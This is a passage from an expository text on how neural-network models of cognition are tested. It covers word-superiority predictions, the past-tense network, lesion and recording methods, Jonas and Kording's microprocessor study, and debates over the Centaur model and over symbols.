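A prediction for new stimuli is most useful when a rival theory predicts a different result. Thomas and McClelland describe a hand-wired model of letter recognition in which units for words send activity back to units for their letters. This helps the model recognise letters in pronounceable made-up words, even though it has no spelling rules. The model also predicts a benefit for letters in SPCT, which breaks English spelling rules but shares three letters with each of SPAT, SPIT and SPOT. Rumelhart and McClelland reported in 1982 that people show this benefit. Their result favours similar words over spelling rules as the explanation. A test with pronounceable strings could not have separated the two explanations, because both predict a benefit for those strings.

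Researchers can also use the course of learning to distinguish between models that end up with the same responses, but only if the models' training resembles the learner's experience. The 1986 past-tense network first learned ten verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten sweeps, its designers switched to a set of 410 verbs, 334 of them regular. The network then began to add *-ed* to irregular verbs it had previously got right, as children do. Critics objected that the sudden change in the training set seemed to have caused the errors. According to Thomas and McClelland, later networks showed the same pattern with a vocabulary that grew smoothly or stayed fixed. These later results answer the objection better than the original network's match with children did.

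Damage can reveal differences that don't show in normal behaviour. For example, losing one H1 would stop an animal from escaping if it had only one, but not if it had a second copy. The pattern of errors matters more than the fact that one ability fails and another survives, since Chater and Bullinaria found such dissociations in networks without separate modules.

Recordings of brain activity can test whether the stages between stimulus and response are similar in the network and the brain. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, reviews evidence that networks trained to recognise objects can predict activity in the visual cortex of primates. Similar activity need not mean similar function, so an overall similarity score is weaker evidence than confirming a specific prediction made by reading the network's weights. To test the reading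 of the example network, one would look for brain cells that respond to food, stop responding when risk is added, and cause eating when stimulated.

### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

These tests rely on the assumption that damaging a system and recording its activity reveal how it works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, checked this assumption on the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. Engineers know how the chip works at every level, and an accurate simulation reproduces all 3,510 of its transistors. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours and applied standard methods from neuroscience.

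| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several "types" | There is one physical type, used in different circuits |
| Removing one transistor at a time | Some transistors are necessary for only one game | They perform general operations, such as addition |
| Relating activity to screen brightness | A few transistors are strongly tuned to the last pixel's brightness | The five examples shown do not directly control it |
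| Predicting one region's activity from another's | The registers influence the accumulator, but not the reverse in Pitfall | Each influences the other |
| Reducing all activity to six components | Some components follow the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real, but they explain little about the computation |

Removing a transistor had no effect in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. Removing any of the other 385 stopped some games but not others. A researcher might call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", although it may be part of an adder that the game happens to use at startup. The methods found some real structure, including correct links between regions, but they did not show that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and then carries it out, which is the explanation engineering students learn.

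The same mistakes are possible in the example network. Silencing H2 abolishes eating, but calling it the eating unit would leave out the conditions that activate it. Recordings can mislead too. H1 is at 0 whenever the network eats, which might suggest that H1 suppresses eating, but when H1 is silenced, danger still suppresses eating through H2. A result from silencing or tuning therefore needs a mechanism to explain it, and in a small network a reader can look for that mechanism in the weights.

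Jonas and Kording acknowledge several limits to the comparison. A team designed the chip, whereas brains evolved. Neurons work in parallel and have far more inputs than transistors do. The simulation was also too slow to play the games, so the "behaviours" were only the games starting up, and none isolated a single operation. They suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one calculation. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that nobody knows whether the brain has a hierarchy of modules like the chip's. If it doesn't, failing to find such a hierarchy on a chip is weaker evidence about the prospects for reverse engineering brains.

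Lindsay thinks trained networks are better for testing these methods because their units sum weighted inputs roughly as neurons do. Nobody knows in advance how a trained network solves its task, so the analyst can't steer towards a familiar answer. Lindsay counts an analysis as successful if it predicts the results of further experiments on the network. Some methods also do badly on trained networks. Several studies found that the selectivity of single units is a poor guide to how well the network performs, and that strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance.

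The chip results are still relevant. A method that leads researchers to conclude wrongly that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong could mislead them just as badly about a neuron, and the mistake would be much harder to find in a brain.

### Prediction on a larger scale

The debate revived in 2025 with Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained further on over ten million responses from about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. It predicted people's choices better than the models specialised for each task. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) call Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanisms.

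Orr and colleagues argue that a theory of cognition has to rule something out. No serious theory of memory lets memories become more available as time passes, but Centaur could learn to reproduce such data if trained on them. It has 70 billion parameters, about 7,000 for every choice in its training data. They also note that Centaur was given written descriptions of experiments that people had often done with pictures and timed signals, and that nobody had tested people on the written versions for comparison. Their demand for mechanisms repeats McCloskey's argument, which was about networks far easier to read than Centaur.

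A network that nobody can read can still help improve a theory. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a method that compares a network's predictions with those of an interpretable theory, one data point at a time. Where the network does much better, the theory is missing something, but a person still has to work out why it fails there. One network, trained on about 13,000 problems of risky choice, captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. Using networks this way is close to the role that McCloskey allowed them.

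*The New Associationism* (2026) is closer to Seidenberg's position. It looks for lessons about human learning in the general structure of learning in today's AI, and does not address whether brains implement anything like a transformer. This approach avoids claims about individual units, but it also lacks the detailed predictions about damage and recordings that could link a particular model to a brain.

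*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that networks now produce the behaviours that researchers once took as evidence that people think with symbols and rules. Anyone defending symbols as the mechanism of thought now needs either new kinds of evidence or a demonstration that the networks themselves implement symbols. Small networks are practical for developing the second kind of argument, because a person can check a proposed rule against every weight. The additive rule proposed for the balance-scale network shows how easily such an argument can go wrong.
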